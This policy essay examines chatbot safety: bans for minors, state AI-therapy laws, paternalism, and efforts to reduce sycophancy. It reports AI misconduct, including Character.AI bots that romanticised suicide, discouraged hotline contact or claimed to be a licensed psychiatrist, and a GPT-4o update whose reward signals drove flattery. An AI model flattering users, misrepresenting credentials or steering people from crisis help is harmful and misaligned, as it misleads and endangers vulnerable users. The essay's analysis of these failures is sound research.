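### Should children have to wait until chatbots are safe?

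Supporters of restrictions argue that children are more vulnerable than adults. James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, says in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* that the research is clear that no one under 18 should use unsafe companion chatbots. Ambrose opposes bans but agrees that children are worse than adults at telling the real from the imaginary. For example, a ten-year-old may believe that a chatbot character misses them.

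The main experiments on sycophancy tested adults, so they can't show how much more it affects children, and saying "the research is clear" is too strong. The case for acting now relies more on precaution than on this evidence. Death is irreversible, and companies released these products without first showing that they were safe for children. Companies should therefore have to prove the products are safe before children use them. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in New York's Assembly, made a similar appeal when he said that lawmakers could no longer tell parents they were not taking children's safety seriously.

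Character.AI's record supports the demand for proof. Futurism's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026) describes chatbots whose profiles advertised skill in "suicide prevention" but which romanticised suicide in conversation. One responded as if offended when the reporters said they wanted human help, and discouraged them from contacting a hotline. The company had told parents that the platform was safe for users aged 13 and over.

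Precaution can also count against a ban, because a suicidal teenager who loses access to a chatbot may tell nobody. Ambrose notes that in 2021 the main American associations of paediatricians and child psychiatrists joined children's hospitals in declaring a national emergency in young people's mental health. The declaration shows how many need help, but it isn't evidence that chatbots provide it. The trials that found benefits, such as those of Therabot and ChatGPT, also tested adults, so both sides are applying research on adults to children.

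ITIF also argues on free-expression grounds that a ban may violate the First Amendment, because it keeps minors, and adults who can't or won't prove their age, away from a great deal of lawful speech. Some teenagers ask a chatbot about their sexuality or health because they don't feel safe asking at home. A rule that requires a parent's consent helps teenagers least when their parent is the problem. Tech:NYC adds that New York's vague wording may itself be unconstitutional.

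Ambrose's defence of sycophancy is less convincing. Users in the *Science* experiments preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad, and Ambrose infers that users are likely to most enjoy affirming language combined with safe systems. But the same experiments found that sycophancy made people less willing to repair their relationships. Enjoyment is also not enough to justify it, since parents sensibly limit some things that their children enjoy.

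The case for precaution seems strongest against characters that act as a child's lover or claim professional skills, because children can get comfort and information without either. It is much weaker against general-purpose chatbots, where a ban would also take away help with schoolwork and answers to ordinary health questions. Age also matters, but New York applies the same rule to a nine-year-old and a student who turns 18 next week. The American Academy of Pediatrics, by contrast, recently replaced its fixed screen-time limits with guidance that considers the individual child.

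### What the therapy bans forbid

State laws on AI therapy protect adults as well as children, but they are narrower than headlines suggest. Most prohibit offering or advertising therapy, not every conversation in which a chatbot comforts someone. The table uses the account in Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, which the app company veisund published in October 2026:

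| State | What the law does | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Forbids offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Clinicians may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk therapeutically with clients. | $10,000 |
| Nevada | Forbids AI providers to present a system as a therapist or doctor, or to offer one "specifically programmed" for mental health care. | $15,000 |
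| Tennessee | Forbids advertising or presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. | $5,000 |
| Utah | Allows mental health chatbots, but requires them to disclose that they are AI and bars companies from selling what users type. | $2,500 |

Rhode Island copied the structure of Illinois's law in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month, bringing Moen's count to six states. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine, for a total of seven. Utah doesn't belong on a list of bans, because its law permits these chatbots. Colorado and Maine may have such laws even though Moen omits them, because he lists only laws he could read in an official source. Both lists include Tennessee, although its law restricts only how companies describe a product. Of the states whose wording Moen checked, only four forbid offering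 the therapy itself.

Someone in Chicago can presumably still ask Claude how to get through a bad night, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude as therapy. But if a chatbot guides the same person through weekly exercises for panic attacks, a regulator might call that therapy no matter how the company markets it.

The bans may therefore most restrict the products with the best evidence. Dartmouth would probably break Illinois's law by offering Therabot to the public there, even if clinicians checked its conversations, because the chatbot would be conducting the therapy. Nevada's rule has a similar effect because the Dartmouth team built Therabot specifically for mental health care. ChatGPT has weaker evidence and no clinician on call, but it can stay on the market because its maker makes fewer claims about what it can do.

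Legislators have good reason to target false claims of expertise, because they can make people trust advice they would otherwise question. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. Tennessee's law addresses this kind of deception but still allows companies to offer tested products if they describe them honestly.

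ITIF prefers Utah's approach over a ban. According to Ambrose, Utah's law involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing these chatbots, and calls for tests to ensure that they pose no greater risk than a human therapist. This standard is demanding, but a good product could meet it. In Illinois, a chatbot cannot earn a licence to practise therapy, however well it performs.

### Competent adults are the hard case

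Most people accept that adults may overrule children for their own good. It is harder to justify overruling a healthy woman of 40 who talks to ChatGPT about her marriage every night. She knows it is a program and finds it helpful, though its advice may still be bad.

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, and philosophers distinguish two kinds. Soft paternalism allows interference only when someone doesn't understand what they are choosing or can't choose freely. John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism would let us stop him even if he knew about the danger and wanted to cross anyway.

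A soft paternalist could argue that the woman doesn't know the risk she is taking. Participants in the Stanford research rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, so she may not notice that hers is flattering her. This justifies telling her about sycophancy and banning false claims of expertise. It also supports interrupting someone in a manic state who hasn't slept for two nights, at least until they can think clearly again.

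But sycophancy warnings had no clear effect on how right people thought they were. That result doesn't give a soft paternalist grounds to take away the woman's access, because an influence can persist after a warning without making her choice unfree. Friends and advertisements also influence people who know they are being flattered. If every such influence made a choice unfree, soft paternalism would permit nearly everything that hard paternalism does.

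To justify shutting a user out, a hard paternalist must show that she would be better off without the chatbot, but not that she is confused. There is little evidence that she would be better off, because the known effects on ordinary adults are small to moderate and no trial has tested whether people judge their own quarrels better without a chatbot. So even a hard paternalist doesn't yet have a good case for shutting her out. A long trial that found serious harm would change that.

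Defenders of the therapy bans can reply that these laws restrict sellers, and that the woman remains free to confide in ChatGPT. An unlicensed human can't sell therapy to her either. This is a good answer to the charge that the bans override her choices, but a partial one, because she can't choose a therapy chatbot if no company may offer one.

Her husband might object for a different reason. The conversation could end his marriage, and he isn't part of it. Restricting the chatbot to protect him wouldn't be paternalistic, but her sister could give her equally one-sided advice, and nobody would propose barring them from talking. His interests are a reason to make the chatbot fairer to people outside the conversation, and to intervene when violence is threatened.

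### Where do excluded users go?

An excluded user may turn to other people, to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, or to nobody. No published data seem to show where Character.AI's teenage users went after the ban, and the study of their posts ended eight months before it.

Indirect evidence suggests that many of those shut out will not turn to people instead, since few of the adults whom Zhao and colleagues paid to give up AI mentioned doing that. Some minors will get around the ban, as many already do with chatbots' minimum age of 13. Others may find a new app. Scott Kollins, chief medical officer of the online safety company Aura, told Decrypt that companion apps rebrand and change their names to avoid scrutiny.

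A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose teenagers have 1,000 conversations about suicide with a chatbot that mishandles 5% of them, and that an unguarded app would mishandle 20%. These rates are invented. Before a ban, 50 conversations go wrong. Afterwards, the number depends on how many move to the other app:

- If 10% move, 100 × 0.20 = 20 go wrong.
- If 25% move, 250 × 0.20 = 50 go wrong.
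- If 40% move, 400 × 0.20 = 80 go wrong.

With these rates, a ban reduces the number of bad replies only if fewer than a quarter of the conversations move to the other chatbot. This comparison makes the ban look better than it is, because it leaves out the 950 conversations that the first chatbot handled acceptably. Some of those teenagers would get no reply at all under a ban. The better the chatbot that excludes them, the fewer conversations need to move before the ban does more harm than good, so a ban makes most sense for the worst products.

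If Illinois keeps a therapy chatbot off the market, its users will probably turn to a general-purpose chatbot that the law doesn't restrict. People who would have paid a human therapist may still do so, but those who chose a chatbot because they couldn't afford a therapist are unlikely to.

New York's law gives researchers a chance to measure displacement among minors. Before 1 January 2027, they could ask teenagers there and in a state without such a law which chatbots they use, whom they talk to when upset, and how lonely they feel, then ask the same teenagers again some months later. If researchers wait until the law is in force, they will have to rely on what teenagers remember about their earlier habits.

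## Could a less agreeable model make warnings and restrictions unnecessary?

Warnings, time limits and exclusion do not change the chatbot's replies. Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, conclude that preventing the effects of such advice will probably depend mainly on changing the model. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) propose a fix that developers could build in, so users would not have to learn to phrase their messages more carefully. If it worked, nobody would lose access or have to prove their age, and a man who has quarrelled with his sister could take it more seriously when the chatbot agreed with him.

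Jiang and colleagues doubt that companies will remove flattery completely. They argue that developers have little reason to, because it keeps users engaged, and they built their detector as an alternative. Since 2025, developers have made their models less sycophantic, but some users have objected strongly.

### The update that flattered too much

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

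In the last stage of training, the model writes answers and several "reward signals" score them, for instance on whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

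An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins:

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

If each signal counts for half, the frank answer scores 6.5 and the flattering one 7.5. Training now pushes the model toward flattery, even though nobody has told it to flatter.

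OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they had the same bias. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

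By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users like the model. The episode shows how quickly a developer can change the advice that millions of people receive. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

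### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o went offline. Free Press Journal reports that over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% described it as a companion. The people who posted are unlikely to be typical users, but some of them clearly felt the change of model as a loss.

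OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. More than 21,000 people had signed a petition to keep it, and one woman told the BBC she had cried over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, according to Entrepreneur. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that other users tried to build their own versions.

OpenAI pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that share was low partly because only subscribers could choose it. It may also have represented a lot of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in spring 2025, and 0.1% of that is 500,000.

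These users missed the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored after the April update, which had lasted only a few days. The restored version also had a reputation for telling people what they wanted to hear. We can't tell how many users missed the flattery and how many missed its humour or its way of writing stories. OpenAI has since tried to satisfy such preferences with settings. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* describes a "Friendly" style and adjustments for warmth and enthusiasm.

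### How Anthropic tried to train sycophancy out of relationship advice

Anthropic began with its study of how people ask Claude for guidance. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. This produced the rates mentioned earlier, 9% for all guidance conversations and 25% for those about relationships. The rate for spirituality was even higher, at 38%, but Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. They made up 12% of guidance conversations, so their share of the sycophantic ones was:

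0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 33%

Claude often simply agreed that the other person was in the wrong. In other conversations, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

Anthropic noticed that Claude tended to give way under pressure. It was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. Users also pushed back more often about relationships (21% of conversations) than about other topics (15% on average). But this difference explains very little of the higher rate for relationships. If pushback adds 9 percentage points to the risk of sycophancy, 6 points more pushback adds only:

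0.06 × 9 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall average. This may be because pushback has a much stronger effect in these conversations. Anthropic also blames users' one-sided accounts, which seems the likelier explanation because Claude gets only one side even when the user doesn't push back.

To train its next models, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two answers to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the answers followed Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

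Anthropic stress-tested the new model on real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. The new model received the first part of each one, with the earlier replies presented as its own, and had to continue from there. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so becoming frank after ten flattering replies is harder than being frank from the start.

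In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It also improved on topics that the training scenarios had not covered. When one user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, the older Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

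### What "half the rate" leaves open

We can't infer that sycophancy in everyday conversations about relationships fell from 25% to 12.5%, because the 25% comes from a broad sample of conversations, while the stress test used only conversations that had already gone wrong. The improvement in ordinary use could be larger, because the test was deliberately hard. But if many of the test conversations came from Opus 4.6, the comparison was biased against that model, because Anthropic chose conversations in which it had failed.

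Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many other things change between one model and the next. To find out whether the data helped, it would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the relationship scenarios and one without. That would be expensive for a leading model, but Anthropic could do it with a small one.

Another weakness is that a Claude model graded the conversations and another copy of Claude had graded the training answers, so Opus 4.7 may partly have learned to give answers that Claude grades highly. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand. When Dubois and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score the same replies, Sonnet rated them as much more sycophantic. In their statistical model, the gap between the two graders (1.44) was almost as large as the gap between the replies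 of GPT-4o and GPT-5 (1.56). A rate of 9% or 25% might therefore have been very different if another company's model had done the grading. The choice of grader matters less for the comparison between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, provided that the same grader scored both and was not biased towards either.

Anthropic also measured only what Claude wrote, so it doesn't know whether people who use Opus 4.7 judge their quarrels more fairly, or are more willing to apologise, than people who used the older model.

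### Are newer models from other companies less sycophantic?

Dubois and colleagues found GPT-4o more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jiang and colleagues included more recent models in their test of whether a model reverses its own verdict to suit the user. All eight commercial models from OpenAI and Google, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, reversed their verdicts in at most 17.5% of cases. The average was 40% for Mistral, 35% for Qwen and 30% for Gemma, three families of models that anyone can download. More capable models generally did better.

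However, newer models aren't always steadier. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its verdict in only 5.3% of cases, while the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash must have done so in roughly 9% or more, because the three Gemini models averaged 11% and none was above 17.5%. GPT-4.1 mini, at 6.7%, also did better than the 12% average for the five OpenAI models, three of which were newer.

This test also misses a lot of what makes sycophancy hard to resist in a personal conversation, because each reply had to begin with "good" or "bad" and could not directly address the user's preference. A model could pass and still spend three paragraphs telling someone that reading their girlfriend's messages was understandable. The researchers did not test Claude, so their results can't confirm Anthropic's.

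### Turning statements into questions

A developer can also make a model less sycophantic by changing its input, without retraining it. Dubois and colleagues ran the UK AI Security Institute experiment in which models were less sycophantic when users asked a question than when they made a statement. They took 40 questions that have no clear answer, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?", and rewrote each one in ten other ways, for example as a plain statement, as something the user believed, or as something the user was convinced of. This gave them 440 prompts with closely matched content.

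GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every prompt ten times. The graders scored each reply from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement, so the maximum was 15 points. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Scores for the other prompts were 24 percentage points higher, which would be 3.6 points if the researchers mean a share of the full scale. But the median score was 1, so a minority of very sycophantic replies must account for most of the gap.

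The researchers then tried three ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements. The percentages below are calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model. They show how far each method lowered the odds that a reply would score above any given level of sycophancy:

| Method | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Tell the model to rewrite the statement as a question, then answer that | 62% |
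| Have a separate model rewrite the statement and pass on only the question | 81% |

The last method probably works best because the model that answers gets no information about how convinced the user is. The middle one needs only an extra instruction in the system prompt. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, recommends this to developers.

Turning everything users write into questions would be risky. "I was right to leave the party" becomes a useful question, but "He pushed me last night" would become "Did he push me last night?", which turns a report of violence into something to debate. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what users mean on sensitive subjects, and they suggest exceptions where people explicitly want reassurance. A developer could have the model rewrite users' opinions but not their descriptions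 of events. That still needs testing, because the experiment used single, artificial messages about general claims, not long accounts of somebody's marriage.

### Warmth can make a model less honest

Developers also want their chatbots to be kind, which may make them less frank. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations whose answers they had rewritten in a warmer style. They then asked the models factual and medical questions, with and without a mistaken belief added by the user.

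The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user expressed a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points, and the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm the belief. When the user said they were sad, the gap was 11.9 points. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

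As a check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models mostly did as well as the originals or better, so extra training alone can't explain the errors. The warm models also kept nearly all their general knowledge and mathematical ability, so a developer who ran only standard tests would probably not notice a problem.

The study doesn't prove that a kind chatbot has to be dishonest. The researchers' version of warmth included "validating language", which is already close to sycophancy, so they may have taught the models to agree as well as to be kind. They also asked questions that had correct answers, which most quarrels don't, so the results may not apply to advice about relationships. Developers who want a warm, frank model could train it on affectionate answers that contradict the user. But those who train a model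 to be warmer should check whether it has also become more agreeable, especially with unhappy users.

### When users can choose, many choose flattery

Even if developers can build a frank model, people may not want to talk to it. In their research on sycophantic advice, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 Americans discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Each conversation lasted three turns. Of the participants, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a clear difference.

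People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often called its advice the most objective. This is slightly encouraging for developers because it suggests that many people want to feel understood rather than to be told they are right. A chatbot that showed that it understood the user's situation before disagreeing might have done better than either alternative. After only three turns, participants had little more than a first impression, and 45.4% of them still chose one of the less flattering chatbots.

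People might also value agreement less once they know it was mistaken. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes a registered experiment on this, in which 800 Americans rate an AI's answers either before or after learning which ones are correct. When users ask about a quarrel, though, they rarely learn the correct answer.

The choice experiment also counts against relying on personality settings. If a developer makes the default model frank but offers a more validating style, the people who most want validation will probably select it. Anthropic found that users can also push a model towards agreement by arguing with it. And a company that doesn't offer a validating style may lose some users to one that does, which is the commercial pressure Jiang and colleagues describe.

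### Four replies to one message

"Less agreeable" can mean several things. Suppose a woman writes that her husband forgot their anniversary, so she spent two nights at her mother's and ignored his calls. He says she frightened him. She is convinced she was right to teach him a lesson.

The chatbot can't see what lies behind the message. Perhaps the husband forgot because his father was taken to hospital that day. Or perhaps he screams at her whenever she complains, and she left because she was afraid to mention the anniversary. The replies below are invented:

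| Style | Reply | If his father was in hospital | If he screams at her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | "You stood up for yourself. He needed to learn how much this matters to you." | She is less likely to apologise. | She feels supported, but the chatbot misses that she is afraid. |
| Neutral | "Some people would understand your reaction. Others would say you should have answered his calls." | She has a reason to reconsider, though she may ignore it. | She may wonder whether she is to blame. |
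| Challenging | "Ignoring his calls for two days was a punishment, and he had good reason to worry." | She may apologise. | She may go home and apologise to a man she fears. |
| Question-asking | "What happened that evening before you left? How does he usually react when you tell him you're hurt?" | She may mention the hospital. | She may mention the screaming. |

The challenging reply is the best of the four in one situation and the worst in the other, but a developer who judged a model only by how often it disagreed with users would reward this reply in both. Dubois and colleagues similarly warn that reducing sycophancy too aggressively could do harm where people need emotional support.

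The neutral reply can still sway the user, even though it looks safer. Cheng and colleagues found that people often take such replies as quiet approval, so a woman who is already convinced may take from it only that some people would understand.

Only the reply that asks questions could help in both situations, but the chatbot has to act on her answers. If she says that her father-in-law was in hospital, it should tell her that ignoring the calls was unkind, however much the forgotten anniversary hurt. If she describes the screaming, it should stop treating this as a quarrel about an anniversary and ask whether she feels safe. A chatbot that only asked more questions would be avoiding disagreement more politely. Questions may also fail, because she may not know about the hospital or may be too upset to answer.

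Ibrahim and colleagues compared the first three styles in their trial and found that the sycophantic chatbot gave advice that was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other two did. None of the experiments on quarrels described so far included a chatbot that mainly asks questions. Researchers could easily add one as a fourth group, then measure how right participants think they are and how much they intend to repair the relationship.

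### What a perfectly frank model could not fix

Changing the model helps most with distorted judgement. In the live experiment in *Science*, the chatbot's stance changed how right people thought they were, while warnings about sycophancy had no clear effect. A developer who can make the replies fairer has much less need to warn users about flattery.

But a frank chatbot still hears only one side. The man who quarrelled with his sister may leave out, quite sincerely, the remark that started it. Suppose that a chatbot with no wish to please him would side with him 80% of the time if he was right and, because his story favours him, 70% of the time if he was wrong. If he was equally likely to be right or wrong before he asked, its agreement raises the probability that he was right only to:

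(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.53

The numbers are invented, but even an honest chatbot would not have the sister's account. A reminder that it has heard only one version would therefore still be true and perhaps useful. He might need the reminder more, because people may trust a chatbot that sometimes contradicts them.

The case for relying on a less agreeable model is weaker when the concern is dependence. Making the chatbot less sycophantic should help a little, since the sycophantic version in the three-week trial weakened people's preference for confiding in friends and family. But people who used the neutral chatbot also felt slightly more understood by it as the weeks went on. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that a chatbot with a lasting memory could make people feel known with very little effort, even without flattery. A frank chatbot that is available at any hour and requires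 nothing in return could still replace a friend, and a child could still fall in love with it.

A frank model would remove one likely contributor to delusions, because it would not tell someone that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or agree that their neighbours were spying on them. Crisis detection and human help would still be necessary, because a chatbot can be honest with someone who is suicidal and still fail to notice that they are in danger. Someone deep in a delusion can also leave a chatbot that contradicts them for a downloadable model that agrees, and the first developer can then no longer help them.

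## Should developers decide, or should the law?

A developer that makes its chatbot franker risks losing users to a more flattering one. In the *Science* experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot up to 9% more and were more eager to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and they call for regulation.

### What restraint costs a developer

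Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year. It makes its model franker, its main rival doesn't, and 2% of the subscribers leave:

10,000,000 × 0.02 × $240 = $48 million a year

If every company had to make the same change, those subscribers would have few flattering chatbots to move to, and most of the loss would disappear. A company that wants to restrain its model may therefore prefer a law that also binds its competitors. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues for a common "safety floor", with regulators recalling unsafe companion chatbots as they recall cars and medicines. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly backed California's Adam's Law. Wanting its competitors to face the same rules may be one reason, although backing a child safety law is also good publicity.

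I made up the 2% figure, and nobody outside the companies knows the real one. Participants in the *Science* experiments only said what they intended to do, and those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful. Companies also have commercial reasons to limit their models' flattery. A business customer can lose money if a chatbot praises a bad plan. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, although no law required it to.

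These pressures work less well for private quarrels, where much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers and have no subscription to cancel, such as a sister whose brother never apologizes to her.

Another argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know their systems best. They can study millions of conversations, and OpenAI replaced a faulty model in about a day. Legislatures are much slower. California passed rules for minors in October 2025 and by September 2026 had voted to replace them. This is a good reason to let developers choose how to make a chatbot safer, but a weaker reason to let them judge whether they have succeeded, since they would be grading their own products with data that outsiders can't see.

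### Twelve states with companion chatbot laws

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve American states with companion bot laws on 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Counts vary depending on what people include. For example, Ambrose lists New Hampshire among the states that require a protocol for suicidal users, but it isn't one of the twelve. Adam's Law and New York's S9051B came later, in states that were already on the list.

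All twelve states require companies to tell users, at least in some circumstances, that they are talking to an AI, and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Ten already had extra safeguards for minors, and S9051B adds them in New York, which leaves only Rhode Island without them. Several states forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals, and Colorado also forbids them to pose as dietitians or lawyers.

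The details differ considerably, as the two oldest laws show. The table is based on the text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), which created Article 47:

| Duty | California's SB 243 | New York's Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | To known minors, and to adults if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human | To everyone at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough |
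| Repeated reminders | Every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours for everyone |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users to crisis services, and publish the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer users to crisis services |
| Safeguards for minors | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions | None |
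| Claims to be a licensed professional | No rule | No rule |
| Who may sue | Anyone injured by a violation, for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |

Adam's Law replaces the Californian duties towards minors, but the crisis protocol and the right to sue remain for adults.

An adult who knows that ChatGPT is a program may never receive a disclosure under SB 243. This matters little, because the AI disclosure in the banner experiment had no detectable effect. The crisis protocol matters more, but both laws leave open what the chatbot should do after giving the user a phone number. Under Oregon's law, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the company must use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot should intervene further. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested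 differed most in this situation.

### Is ChatGPT a companion?

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, above all whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship. ChatGPT can do both for someone who talks to it about their marriage every night. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, but ChatGPT has broader uses.

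The law firm ZwillGen also says the definition is presumably aimed at most general-purpose models. An analysis for the California State Assembly supports this reading, because it names ChatGPT alongside companion chatbots and describes sycophancy as the chief concern about both. Adam's Law uses the same definition and is named after a boy who talked to ChatGPT, so it would be odd if the definition excluded ChatGPT.

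New York's Article 47 instead depends on what a chatbot is designed to do. The company must have designed it to simulate a sustained human-like relationship in three ways, all of which the definition requires:

1. It remembers earlier conversations and the user's preferences to personalise the exchange.
2. It asks emotional questions that the user didn't prompt.
3. It keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

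ChatGPT can clearly do the first and third. The second is doubtful, because ChatGPT mostly asks about feelings in response to something the user has written. OpenAI could also rely on the exemption for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but that would be harder to defend while OpenAI publishes advice on how ChatGPT should discuss break-ups. Mondaq's *New York's safeguards for AI companions are now in effect* argues that the law also covers chatbots that merely act as companions. That reading fits the law's purpose better than its wording.

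By my reading, SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while Article 47 certainly covers Replika but may not cover these three. Under Article 47's narrower definition, a company could avoid the duty to detect suicidal users by making sure its chatbot never asks unprompted how someone feels. SB 243's broader definition prevents this, but it also applies to a chatbot that most people use to write emails. The California Broadband & Video Association objected to this breadth and asked legislators to adopt New York's definition, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

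### Counting notices

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report publicly each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and to describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. Ambrose describes this as reporting on the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't require that. A count of referrals can't show whether chatbots made anyone more or less suicidal, or whether users contacted the services.

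The count can even mislead. Suppose two companies each have 1,500 users at risk of suicide. The first detects 90% of them and reports 1,350 referrals, while the second detects 30% and reports 450. A newspaper might conclude that the first chatbot attracts or creates three times as many suicidal users, when its company simply detects more of them. False alarms would distort the figures further. Companies that search hardest for problems will look worst unless all companies use the same method, and SB 243 requires only that the methods be "evidence-based".

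A more useful report would give the share of suicidal users who received an appropriate response over a whole conversation, as judged by outside clinicians using a common test. Companies already know how many people tapped the helpline card, and the report could include that number too.

SB 243 originally included outside audits, but legislators replaced them with self-reporting before it passed, and the bill lost some supporters as a result, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Adam's Law brings audits back for products that children use. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* calls it the first American law to require independent child safety audits.

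It also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from giving children excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". According to National Law Review, a child who suffers actual harm because a company broke this rule can sue, though emotional harm has to be serious. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. But because the rule only requires reasonable measures, a company could comply even if its chatbot still flatters children.

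One provision does require companies to collect evidence from users. From 2028, they must test every two years whether a representative sample of children and parents can find, understand and use the safety controls. This is better than assuming that parents will find a setting because it exists, but it doesn't show whether using the controls makes children any better off.

### China, the European Union and Washington

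China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that combined notices with demands on the product itself. Providers would have had to remind users to pause after two hours, and have a human take over any conversation in which a user spoke explicitly of suicide. The draft also barred providers from designing services to replace human contact. A human takeover provides much more help than a helpline number, but it requires enough trained staff and lets a stranger read the conversation.

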